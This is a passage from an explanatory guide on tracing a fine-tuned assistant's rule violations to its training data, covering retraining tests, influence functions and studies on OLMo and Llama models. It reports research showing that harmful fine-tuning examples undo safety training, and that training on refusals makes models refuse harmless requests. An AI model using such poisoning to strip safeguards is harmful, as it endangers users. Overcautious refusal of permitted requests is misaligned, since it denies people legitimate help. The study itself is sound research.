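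The community has to resolve that disagreement. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) suggests using models of individual annotators to find examples that need more data from a particular community or a decision by its members. Influence scores could also help find these examples. In a second use of InfFeed, Banerjee and colleagues had people recheck only the machine-labeled examples that harmed the model's predictions, which led to just 7 to 21 label changes per dataset. On the hate speech data, 17 changes raised accuracy from 61% to 65%, compared with 67% when people had labeled everything. On one of the stance datasets, though, 17 changes closed only two points of a nine-point gap.

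A forum could review that many conflicts in one evening. The moderators would show members both sides of each conflict, with the rule and the volunteers' reasons but without the scores, and record the members' decision as a note to the rule. If members remain evenly split, the developer can leave both examples out until the members settle the question.

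## Testing a trace by changing the data and retraining

Suppose the moderators find 100 suspect examples among the 4,000, including swapped preference pairs, chatbot answers that mention a starting dose, and demonstrations written under an old rule. Most of them contradict the current rule and need correcting anyway, but only a retraining test can establish whether they made the assistant suggest doses.

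### The procedure

A retraining test has six steps:

1. Write down which examples will change, how they will change, and what result would count as success.
2. Change those examples and nothing else.
3. Train from the base model again, with the same settings and data order.
4. Measure the violation rate on new questions.
5. Make the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen examples, then train and measure again.
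6. Repeat the comparison with several random seeds.

Starting step 3 from the current assistant would be a mistake, because it has already learned from the suspects. Deletions also make it harder to keep the data order the same. If the developer trains on 16 examples at a time and deletes 16, every later example moves one batch earlier. She can avoid this by leaving the examples in place and multiplying their loss by zero.

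Step 4 requires new questions because reusing the old ones would exaggerate the improvement. Suppose the trace used the 30 questions that the assistant had answered by suggesting a dose, but the assistant suggests one only about half the time when asked these questions. If the unchanged assistant were asked all 30 again, it would break the rule on only about 15, which would look like a 50% improvement. As in the earlier checks, the new set should include permitted requests, and the moderators should judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

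### How many answers to read

If the old assistant suggests a dose in 60 of 1,000 answers and the new one in 40, the rate has fallen from 6% to 4%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) = 0.0097, or 0.97 percentage points

The drop of 2 points is about 2.05 standard errors. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time. With 500 answers per model, the same drop is 1.45 standard errors, and a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 15% of the time.

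Even with 1,000 answers per model, a test will find a significant difference between true rates of 6% and 4% only slightly more than half the time. Raising that to 90% takes about 2,500 answers per model. These figures assume that every answer responds to a different question. Two answers to each of 500 questions carry less information, because a question that gets a dose in one answer tends to get one in the other.

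### Training twice on the same data

So far, the calculation accounts for randomness in the choice of questions and the sampling of answers, but not in training. A random seed sets the order of the training batches and the starting values of any new weights, such as those in a LoRA adapter. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

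Retraining with a different seed can change test scores substantially. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with LoRA to reason in Greek. They ran one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got test scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any single-run difference they had attributed to better data or a better training recipe, and about twice the margin of error from the choice of test questions.

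Some behaviors varied much less than others across the three models. All three almost always reasoned in Greek, but they omitted the final line the prompt had asked for in 10%, 41% and 3% of answers. If a community had a rule about that line, one unlucky run could be mistaken for a serious fault in the data.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured something closer to the forum's problem. They fine-tuned small open models on ordinary instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and gave the fine-tuned models 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of that gap came from randomness in generating the answers.

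Fixing the seed and data order helps, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the suspect examples. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks with the same random choices and slightly disturbed one of each pair. For networks trained from scratch, changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the two diverge. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, though this varied greatly between tasks. Changing 100 examples also disturbs training, so some of the resulting difference may be unrelated to what those examples teach.

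Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs each version needs:

runs per version ≈ 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured result across runs, and Δ is the difference to detect. The 3.24 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. The table applies the formula to a fall from 6% to 4%, with 1,000 answers per run. It combines the sampling error, about 0.69 percentage points per run, with several possible amounts of training variation.

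| Standard deviation from training alone | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 3 |
| 0.5 points | 4 |
| 1 point | 8 |
| 2 points | 24 |

The forum doesn't know which row applies until it has trained on the unchanged data several times, and a few runs give only a rough estimate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. They would have needed about 11 runs per version to confirm their largest effect, but didn't have the resources for that many. Training a LoRA adapter on 4,000 short examples takes much less compute, so the forum may be able to do more runs. It can also pair each run on the changed data with a run on the unchanged data that uses the same seed. The differences within pairs often vary less than the rates themselves, which reduces the number of runs needed.

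### What an influence score predicts when training is random

If the same data can produce different models, there is no single answer to what the assistant would have done without a given example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. The training data determine this distribution, and an example's influence is how removing the example would change it.

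Mean influence is the change in the average result, but removing an example can also change how much results vary between runs. In a small regression problem, the researchers found an example whose removal barely moved the average but made the results vary much more. For the forum, the equivalent would be an example that keeps the violation rate between 5% and 7%. Without it, the average might still be 6%, but individual assistants might range from 2% to 10%. Someone who retrained only once could wrongly conclude that removing the example had greatly reduced or increased violations.

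Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that when influence functions fail to predict the effect of deleting one example, the cause may be noise rather than a fault in the method. Suppose deleting one of the forum's examples lowers the average violation rate by 0.05 points. That is one-fortieth of the fall from 6% to 4%, so detecting it takes 1,600 times as many runs. If training alone adds a standard deviation of 1 point, the forum would need about 12,000 runs per version, so the only practical test is to change many suspects together.

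The researchers also justify influence functions in a new way that doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum. Under certain assumptions about how training settles, they prove that following an example's effect through a long training run leads to the influence-function formula, apart from movement in flat directions. Shifting a trained model by the predicted amount then gives, approximately, a random draw from the models that training without the example would produce. Their experiments used small networks, and the theorem describes long training runs, so it may not apply to a short fine-tuning run. Still, the developer will have several trained copies of the assistant after repeating her runs, and she can average each example's scores over them instead of relying on one.

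### Choosing a fair control

A random control accounts for the effects of changing any 100 examples, such as having less data to learn from. But random examples can differ from the suspects in ways unrelated to the fault. If most of the suspects are answers about painkillers, deleting them removes much of what the assistant learned about painkillers. The fairest control is then 100 other answers about painkillers, of similar length.

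Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran an unusually careful test of this kind. They trained five small language models from scratch on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used influence functions to find the sentences behind 15 points of grammar. They set aside sentences that directly showed the grammar, deleted the 60,000 highest-scoring of the rest (about 2.5% of the data), and retrained. Each retrained model had the same starting weights, data order and settings as one of the originals.

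In one control, the researchers deleted random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, and in another, they deleted sentences that shared words with the test items. They measured accuracy on sentence pairs they hadn't used for scoring. Deleting the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting the matched random ones for all 15 points of grammar and all five models. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points.

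If both deletions had the same effect, each of the five models would be equally likely to favor either one, and all five would agree with the prediction once in 32 times (½⁵), or about 3%. The researchers also checked whether the sentences mattered only for their own point of grammar. Deleting one point's sentences lowered the score on that point by a median of 11.4 percentage points, but deleting another point's sentences lowered it by only 0.3. The forum could similarly check whether changing the dose suspects affects violations of its other rules.

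The forum could copy this design with five seeds and three versions of the data: one unchanged, one with the suspect examples changed, and one with matched random examples changed. Each seed would get a new random set. That makes 15 runs and, at 1,000 answers each, 15,000 answers. A judge model could screen them, and if it flagged 8%, the moderators would have 1,200 to read, or about 20 hours' work at a minute each. They should also read some of the unflagged answers, in case the judge misses one kind of violation.

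Deletion worked well for Dai and colleagues, but they had trained their models from scratch on the sentences under study, with 40 passes over the data. A fine-tuned assistant has most of its abilities before fine-tuning begins.

### Deleting, doubling and rewriting the same examples

Luo and colleagues ran the most informative retraining test on fine-tuned models so far. They focused mainly on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They fine-tuned four open models, with about 1 to 7 billion weights, on the same 64,000 instructions. They used influence functions to score every example against 300 held-out questions, each paired with an abstaining answer.

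From each model's ranking, they took the 1,600 examples (2.5%) predicted to promote abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most. They tried four changes on each group:

- **Deletion:** remove the examples.
- **Doubled weight:** count each example's loss twice.
- **Rewriting towards abstention:** keep the question but replace the response with one of 80 generic statements that the model can't answer reliably.
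- **Rewriting against abstention:** replace the response with one of 20 generic statements of willingness to comply.

Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order. As controls, the researchers made the same changes to random sets of 1,600 examples.

Deleting the examples scored as discouraging abstention didn't reliably increase it, and neither did doubling the weight of those scored as promoting it, so the scores didn't reliably predict the effects of real changes. The effects were unstable during training, often no better than those of random changes, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Trying other weights, or changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600, didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

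Rewriting the same examples worked much better. The table shows the results of rewriting towards abstention. Each cell gives recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, followed by precision, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate.

| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Examples predicted to discourage abstention rewritten | Examples predicted to promote abstention rewritten |
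|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% / 66% | 39% / 66% | 49% / 62% | 43% / 63% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% / 75% | 48% / 67% | 63% / 64% | 56% / 69% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% / 73% | 47% / 72% | 49% / 72% | 63% / 66% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% / 77% | 50% / 73% | 63% / 68% | 60% / 71% |

Rewriting influential examples raised recall more than rewriting random ones in all eight comparisons, though by only about 2 points in one of them. Rewriting examples to discourage abstention lowered recall. Rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect, as one would expect if the examples affect the model's behavior. Recall rose most on the two kinds of question the researchers had used for scoring. On questions that left out necessary details, rewriting influential examples often had a smaller effect than rewriting random ones.

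On OLMo2-1B, influence functions selected better examples to rewrite than gradient similarity, the loss or a direction in the model's activations. Most of these alternatives did little better than random selection. The ranking from this small model also generally beat random selection on the other three models, so a developer might be able to trace a large assistant's violations with a small model.

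These results are strong evidence for the value of rewriting, with two reservations. The researchers used the same data order throughout, so the effects might differ with another. The 1,600 refusals were also nearly identical, so they taught one simple response many times. A forum would want helpful answers that leave out the dose, and these could have a weaker effect.

### Refusals of harmless requests

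The researchers repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B, this time targeting refusal of harmful requests, which is closer to a rule against suggesting doses. The table shows selected results. WildJailbreak and HarmBench test whether the model refuses harmful requests, and XSTest checks whether it also refuses harmless ones. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Change | Examples changed | WildJailbreak (harmful) | HarmBench | XSTest |
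|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Delete | Predicted to discourage refusal | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| Delete | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Double the weight | Predicted to promote refusal | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Double the weight | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.524 |
| Rewrite as refusals | Predicted to discourage refusal | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.368 |
| Rewrite as refusals | Predicted to promote refusal | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
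| Rewrite as refusals | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite as compliance | Predicted to discourage refusal | 0.471 | 0.584 | 0.420 |
| Rewrite as compliance | Predicted to promote refusal | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite as compliance | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

Deleting examples or doubling their weight again had small, unsystematic effects. Rewriting examples as refusals improved the WildJailbreak score by 4 to 9 points but hardly changed the HarmBench score. Making the model less safe was much easier, since rewriting even random examples as compliance cut the WildJailbreak score by more than half.

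Alongside the improvement, the XSTest score fell from 0.516 to 0.368 and 0.252. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a substantial risk of refusing harmless requests and suggest that their set of harmful prompts was too broad. The evidence is somewhat mixed, since XSTest also fell when rewriting trained the model to comply, and a separate score on harmless WildJailbreak prompts rose when rewriting trained it to refuse. The forum can avoid this ambiguity by counting how many requests the new assistant declines that the rule permits, for example out of 300 such requests among the test questions.

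### A cure doesn't identify the cause

Suppose the developer rewrites the 100 suspects and the violation rate falls from 6% to 3% in every run, while rewriting random examples changes nothing. The forum has a better assistant, and the trace identified examples worth rewriting. But the test doesn't support the conclusion that the original 100 answers caused the violations.

Rewriting makes two changes at once. It removes the old response and adds a new one. In terms of influence scores, the predicted changes in the target measure are:

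deletion: −(old score) / N

rewriting: (new score − old score) / N

If an old response contributes +0.01 to the target after division by N, and its replacement contributes −0.09, then deleting the old response lowers the target by 0.01 and replacing it lowers the target by 0.10. Nine-tenths of the improvement comes from the new response, so the old one could have been a good answer on a relevant topic.

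The abstention results fit this explanation. Deleting the influential examples had no reliable effect, so their original responses probably weren't the main reason the models failed to abstain. Rewriting examples already predicted to promote abstention also helped. In Gemma3-4B, this worked better than rewriting the examples predicted to discourage abstention.

The same problem arises when researchers edit a model's internal components. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component was necessary for the behavior, or that it was the best place to edit. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) edited 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads (components that move information between words) to make it more truthful. With a simple edit, heads that seemed to represent truthfulness worked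 far better than random ones. But when the researchers searched for the best possible edit at each location, random heads often did just as well. So whether a chosen location beats a random one can depend on the kind of change being made.

The forum can separate the two effects by testing the old and new responses in all four combinations. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Without the new responses | With the new responses |
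|---|---|---|
| Old responses kept | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| Old responses removed | 5.8% | 2.9% |

Here the new responses account for nearly all of the drop in the rate. If the old responses had caused the violations, removing them would lower the rate even without replacements, so the lower left figure might be 3%. The first column is an ordinary deletion test, and it needs the same random controls and repeated runs as before.

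If deleting the suspected examples has a clear effect, that is good evidence that they contributed, given this base model and the rest of the data. The lack of an effect is harder to interpret. Unlisted near-duplicates can have the same influence on the model, and the test may be too small to detect a modest improvement. The problem may also come from a combination of ordinary answers. Fraser and colleagues found that a model was much less harmful when they fine-tuned it on its own answers to their instruction questions than when they used the original human-written answers. Those original answers were benign, with no single one at fault, and the dataset left out questions about safety.

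This distinction matters most when the moderators discuss the result with the volunteers who wrote the examples. They can tell a volunteer that rewriting the answers fixed the assistant, but they shouldn't suggest that the original answers broke it, because the result doesn't show that.

### Choosing a repair

A working repair usually helps the forum's members more than a complete explanation does. The best repair depends on what is wrong with the examples, and each carries a different risk that the moderators should check for before training.

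| Repair | When it fits | What to review first |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | The example follows an old rule, or nobody can correct it | Whether it is the only example of something important, such as an overdose |
| Relabel | The rejected response in a preference pair follows the rule and the preferred one doesn't | Both full responses and the volunteer's reason, since the other response may have faults of its own |
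| Rewrite | The question is useful but the response breaks the rule | Whether the new response still helps the member and withholds only what the rule forbids |
| Add examples | The base model already breaks the rule, or the data don't cover a common situation | Whether the new examples include permitted requests as well as forbidden ones, and none of the test questions |
| Clarify the rule | The moderators disagree about what counts as a violation | The disputed cases, with the members who hold each view |

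If the rule needs clarifying, the forum should do that first, because the clarification can change which training examples count as mislabeled. It also changes which answers count as violations in the test. If the members decide that quoting a leaflet is allowed, the moderators must judge the old assistant's answers again under the clarified rule. Otherwise, the clarification alone will make the violation rate appear to fall.

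Rewriting the responses looks like the best option for most of the suspect examples. It worked on two behaviors that resemble withholding a dose, where deletion didn't, and it keeps members' real questions in the data. The new responses should vary in wording and tone, or the assistant may learn a stock phrase along with the rule. A chatbot can draft them, but a member should read every one. Rewriting is less promising for a rule about being patient with newcomers, because nobody can say in one sentence what the corrected response should contain.

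Relabeling is quick and suits a clear mistake. It also reverses what the model learns from the whole pair, including anything good about the response that used to be preferred. In the OLMo 2 experiments, switching thousands of pairs weakened other things the model had learned, even when the pairs came from a targeted list. If the response with the dose was warm and the other was curt, the moderators should rewrite the curt one before making it the preferred response.

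Adding examples makes sense when deletion and rewriting both fail, or when the base model already suggested doses in the earlier check. The most useful additions are pairs of similar questions with different correct answers, such as one about a leaflet and one about tonight's dose. Adding examples does not identify which old ones were responsible, though the forum may not need to know.

If the developer tests several repairs and keeps the one with the lowest violation rate, she should set aside some questions until the forum has made its choice. Suppose five versions of the assistant all have a true violation rate of 5%. With 1,000 answers each, the lowest measured rate will average about 4.2%, and only new questions can show that the version with that rate is no better than the rest.

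## Why tracing often fails on fine-tuned models

A developer who deletes the highest-ranked examples and retrains may find that the violation rate hardly changes. The method may have ranked the wrong examples, or there may be no small set of examples responsible for the violations. *LMD3* (2024) uses the name "data attribution hypothesis" for the belief that specific training examples account for specific model behaviors. It points out that this belief usually includes an unstated assumption that the responsible examples are a small part of the data. That assumption seems to be wrong for many behaviors of fine-tuned language models.

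### Seven behaviors, one success

Rosser and Lee tested it in July 2026, in a project that Josh Engels and Neel Nanda supervised. They imitated, on a smaller scale, the fine-tuning that turned OLMo 3 7B into an assistant. They took the model from before that stage and trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the developers' fine-tuning data.

They then chose seven behaviors that were more common after fine-tuning: using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, favoring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings were valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting something else.

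For each behavior, they ranked the training examples separately with a judge model, EK-FAC, activation differences and a probe. The probe was a simple classifier trained on activations to separate responses with the behavior from those without it. For each ranking, they deleted the top 10%, about 2,500 examples, retrained from the same starting model, and compared the result with deleting 2,500 examples at random. A second round used the top 25%.

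Targeted deletion clearly helped only with refusal. For presenting both sides, deleting progressively more of the examples in the judge model's ranking reduced the behavior no faster than random deletion did.

One apparent success came from a training run that had largely failed to produce an assistant. Deleting the probe's top examples seemed to reduce talk of ethical frameworks, but the retrained model also scored like the base model on the other six behaviors. If a forum's assistant stops suggesting doses after a deletion, the developer should check that it still answers questions and follows the other rules.

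Changing the examples didn't reduce the use of bold text either. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from the training data but kept the words. The retrained model used bold text in as many answers as before.

### The same methods on planted faults

The ranking methods do work in easier conditions. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on this mixture causes emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one kind of bad advice also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Rosser and Lee used each method to choose 6,000 examples to delete.

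| How they chose the examples | Bad examples found | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | none | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 97.3% | 163 | 0.0% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0 | 0.0% |

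The judge model did almost as well as someone who knew where every example came from. EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad examples than activation differences did, yet the model retrained without the examples it flagged gave twice as many misaligned answers. EK-FAC may have missed the more harmful examples, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

Half of this dataset was bad, all of the bad half came from one source, and the researchers knew it caused the behavior. None of this was true of the OLMo 3 data. Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", and Rosser and Lee don't report a run that deleted exactly those 50. They instructed their judge model to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs, such as deference and hedging, so some of the 50 might have ranked low. This weakens the result for that behavior, but another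 of their experiments didn't depend on a ranking.

### What training on coding problems brought out

In that experiment, Rosser and Lee trained one adapter on only the coding problems in the data and another on only the reasoning and science problems. Both models still showed the behaviors, except refusal, which didn't increase. Bold text and validating feelings were less prominent than after full fine-tuning. The liberal lean also appeared after training on code alone, so a handful of political examples can't be its main cause.

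Besides deleting top-ranked examples to test whether refusal depended on them, Rosser and Lee tested whether such examples were enough to produce it. They trained a model on the coding problems plus the top 25% of the refusal rankings, and it refused more often than a model trained on the full data minus the top 10%. The forum's developer could run a similar test by training on the examples for other rules plus the suspected dose examples.

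### Taught or brought out

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the other behaviors. Fine-tuning may teach them through weak signals spread across all the data. Alternatively, the base model may already have them as part of an assistant character, and fine-tuning on almost any assistant's answers may bring that character out.

A rough calculation shows that weak signals alone wouldn't make targeted deletion useless. Suppose 25,000 examples each raise the log-odds of a behavior (the logarithm of the probability that it appears divided by the probability that it doesn't) by 0.0003 on average, and the highest-ranked examples raise it by twice that much. Together, the 25,000 examples raise the log-odds by 7.5, from −4 to 3.5, which increases the behavior's rate from 2% to 97%.

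| Examples deleted | Rate after random deletion | Rate after targeted deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 88% |
| 25% | 84% | 44% |

With 10% deleted, the gap is small enough to miss in a 100-question test, but with 25% deleted, it is obvious. Since Rosser and Lee saw no clear gap at either level, either the signals would have to be spread almost evenly or the rankings would have to miss the stronger examples.

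Several results favor the second explanation for most of the behaviors. The base model is hard to compare with an assistant because it tends to stray from the task, and only 14.5% of its answers were usable. When the researchers counted only usable answers, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay," to keep it on task, it behaved more like the fine-tuned model. This closed the whole gap for some behaviors, but a sizable gap remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, the same three that were weak or absent after training on code.

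In another test, they took answers from the official OLMo 3 assistant, cut each one off just before the behavior appeared, and had both the base model and the assistant continue it. The base model mostly showed the same behaviors, except for validating feelings and refusing.

The base model could have learned these habits before fine-tuning. OLMo 3 first goes through "mid-training" on 100 billion tokens of math, code, instructions and reasoning, and some of the fine-tuning data is adapted from a collection also used in mid-training. So Rosser and Lee repeated part of the study with an earlier copy of the model that had not gone through mid-training. Training this copy into a coherent assistant took four times as long, and the resulting model showed mostly the same behaviors. Deletion worked somewhat better on this model, especially for validating feelings.

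That behavior is harder to explain because fine-tuning seems to have taught it to the mid-trained model, yet deleting examples didn't remove it. I think the base model explains most of the seven behaviors and signals spread across many examples probably explain this one, but Rosser and Lee say that even their general explanation needs more testing.

In an informal update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families. The finding fits both explanations because it doesn't separate what fine-tuning adds from what it brings out.

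### Objections to the OLMo 3 results

The most specific objection came from a reader who quickly repeated the bold-text experiment with Claude's help and found that stripping bold markers from the right examples did reduce bold text in the answers. This reader believed the original test had changed only the coding examples, but the post describes stripping the markers from the training data in general, so the two experiments may have tested different changes.

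The reader also couldn't reproduce the original increase in bold text, from 29% of answers before fine-tuning to 96% after. With the standard chat format, the base model already used bold text in 69% of answers. The reader cautioned that the replication could contain subtle errors and that the questions may have differed. Still, the bold-text result needs a proper replication before anyone relies on it. A higher starting rate would also strengthen the case that fine-tuning mostly brings out a habit the model already had.

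Another commenter, who had worked on *Phantom Transfer*, suggested that both explanations are partly right, because many examples hint at a certain character in ways no reader would notice, and a model that learns the character also learns its other habits. One of the researchers suspected instead that an expert could recognize a subtle meaning in such hints. If so, a pharmacist might see a problem in the forum's synthetic answers that the volunteers and a judge model miss.

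Other limits, which the comments don't mention, are that the imitation assistant learned from 1% of the data and gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official one. A fully trained assistant might depend either more or less heavily on particular examples.

### When the cause is an example nobody wrote

If the base model already breaks a rule, the most useful explanation may be that the training data contains too few examples that follow it. A ranking can't reveal this, because it can only order the examples that exist.

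The contrastive target makes the problem concrete. TracIn's scores ideally add up to the change in the target during fine-tuning, so:

final target = base model's target + sum of all scores

Suppose the target for the question about tonight's tablets is 5 in the base model, so the violating answer is 148 times as probable as the compliant one. During fine-tuning, some of the forum's examples raise the target by a total of 0.8 and others lower it by a total of 3.8. This leaves the target at 2, so the violating answer is still 7.4 times as probable as the compliant one.

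The moderators may well find something wrong with the ten highest-ranked examples. But if the other contributions stay the same, deleting every example that raised the target lowers it only from 2 to 1.2, which leaves the violating answer 3.3 times as probable as the compliant one. The forum's data improved the assistant, but not enough. If 190 good demonstrations produced the 3.8 reduction, each lowered the target by 0.02 on average, and another 200 like them would take it from 2 to −2. In practice, later examples would probably each lower it by less.

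This situation may be common with community rules, because communities often write a rule when assistants' usual behavior annoys them. Suppose the forum's members find "your feelings are valid" patronizing and ban it. If their base model resembles OLMo 3, searching the 4,000 examples for the phrase and deleting every match may achieve little. The assistant needs examples of sympathetic answers that don't use the phrase.

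The developer can use the test with shortened answers to find out whether the habit came from the base model or from fine-tuning. She takes a violating answer, cuts it off after "I'm sorry you're having a rough night", and has the base and fine-tuned models each continue it 100 times. If the base model suggests a dose 60 times and the fine-tuned one 65 times, the habit came from the base model. If the base model does so only five times, the fine-tuned model probably learned the habit from the fine-tuning data, and tracing is worth the effort.

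She can look for gaps in the training data by listing the training prompts closest to each question that led to a violation. If 18 of the 30 violations involve members who take two medicines, but only three of the 4,000 training examples do, the volunteers can write more examples about such members.

The influence formula can also help the developer choose among drafts, because it works for examples outside the training data. Adding an example is the reverse of deleting one, so the predicted change in the target is about score/N. The developer could score 50 drafts and try the ones with the most negative scores. Since Luo and colleagues found that scores predicted the effects of deletion poorly, she should still compare the drafts she selects with randomly chosen ones.

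### When bad examples are rare

Influence functions can miss fine-tuning examples even when those examples caused the behavior. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples. Twenty harmful examples were enough to undo the models' safety training. Models trained with them complied with about 90% of harmful requests, compared with less than 1% for models trained only on harmless examples.

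The researchers then checked how often the top-ranked example for a harmful answer was itself harmful. Each cell lists the result for Llama 2 first, then the result for Mistral. LiSSA, like DataInf, approximates the inverse Hessian.

| Method | 50% of examples harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 95% / 83% | 29% / 35% | 0.1% / 21% |
| LiSSA | 95% / 83% | 41% / 35% | 0.3% / 21% |
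| DataInf | 93% / 93% | 53% / 8% | 7% / 10% |
| Activation similarity | 98% / 100% | 98% / 98% | 98% / 96% |

At 8%, DataInf did about as well as picking at random. For an answer about insider trading, the training example it ranked highest was advice on recycling paper. Mislabeled examples might be 3% of the forum's data, so the right-hand column is closest to the forum's case.

Activation similarity looks nearly perfect only because the table counts just the top example. Among the top 20, it found about half of the harmful examples for Llama 2 at 8%, and only 16% for Mistral. Harmful requests are also unusually easy to match, as they were in the tests of representation gradients.

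Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures, the first of which is damping. Fine-tuned models have very few steep directions, so the damped inverse Hessian treats almost all directions alike, and the score becomes little more than gradient similarity. LiSSA's near-identical results fit this account, but DataInf's often differ. However, gradients tend to lie along the steep directions, where the inverse-Hessian correction can still matter a lot.

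They also found that the accuracy of gradient methods fluctuated during fine-tuning, while that of activation similarity stayed high. This makes it hard to know which saved copy of the model to use with gradient methods.

Their most fundamental criticism is that influence functions measure changes in weights, which may not correspond to changes in behavior. Training on harmful examples moved Llama 2's weights a distance of 0.13, and training on harmless ones moved them the same distance, but the two models behaved completely differently. Distance is therefore a poor guide to behavior, but an influence score also depends on direction. The two models ended up 0.18 apart, which means their weights moved at nearly right angles to each other, so a score can distinguish the two movements.

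These results also seem to conflict with the tests on preference data, where DataInf detected flipped labels better than several alternatives. Those tests averaged the target over at least 171 validation pairs, while Li and colleagues ranked examples separately for each harmful answer. Nobody has shown that this difference explains the different results, but it's another reason for the forum to use all its violations together.

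### Single sources matter less as datasets grow

The most systematic evidence on dataset size comes from image generators. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured how much a generated picture changes when one source is left out of the training data. A source could be a single image, all the photos of one person or all the works of one artist.

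Retraining a model for every source would have taken too long, so they built each generator from components trained on different parts of the data. To remove an artist's influence, they switched off the components trained on that artist's work and generated the picture again from the same random starting point.

Across 24 generators trained on 256 to 162,770 images, any single source mattered less as the number of training images grew. In one generator trained on 1,336 artworks, the training image closest to one of the generated pictures was a painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's work changed the generated picture considerably. In a generator trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to one picture was by Thomas Jones, and removing all of his work left the picture largely unchanged.

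The effect shrank as the dataset grew even when the removed part was a constant share of the data. Dai and Gifford found this by dividing a set of digit images into 96 parts, whatever its total size, and removing one part at a time. They saw the same decline in a smaller test with ordinary models that they retrained from scratch.

They suspect that redundancy is responsible. Many examples in a large dataset teach the same thing, so when some are missing, a model can still learn it from the rest. Because redundancy is a property of the data, they think other kinds of model may show the same effect, but they didn't test language models.

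The forum's 4,000 examples put it near the small end of their range, but a small dataset makes tracing easier mainly for things the base model couldn't have known. If the assistant gives out an old phone number for the forum's own helpline, the examples that contain the number are almost certainly the source. Usual doses are harder to trace because thousands of web pages in the base model's enormous training data also give them, and removing one volunteer's answers can't remove what the model learned from those pages.

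Redundancy among the 4,000 examples can also make tracing harder, because duplicates hide one another's influence. Dai and Gifford suggest that removing near-duplicates from training data might make outputs easier to attribute. The developer could do this with the chatbot's most repetitive answers before training.

### Scoring groups instead of single examples

Dai and Gifford's results don't rule out tracing a behavior to larger groups of training examples. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) consider scores for single documents too noisy to interpret, so they average scores within groups. They sorted 5.7 million documents from OLMo 3's pretraining data into 576 groups by topic and format, such as social life in question-and-answer forums. A group's score is the average influence of its documents on all the questions in a test.

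Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the average over n examples has an error √n times smaller than a single score, or about 14 times smaller for a group of 200. Errors that a whole group shares, such as a bias towards short answers, don't cancel.

The researchers checked their scores by making the model unlearn the highest-scoring documents on a topic, then comparing the damage with that from unlearning random documents on the same topic. The later version of the paper, *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, gives the extra loss of accuracy on four tests:

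| Test | Median extra loss |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about social situations | 1.60 points |
| Science and math knowledge | 0.20 points |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 points |
| Science reasoning | −0.26 points |

Only the first result is clear, and the last is in the wrong direction. Group scores are easier to interpret than individual scores, but they can still be wrong. These results also come from pretraining data, with up to 10,000 sampled documents per group.

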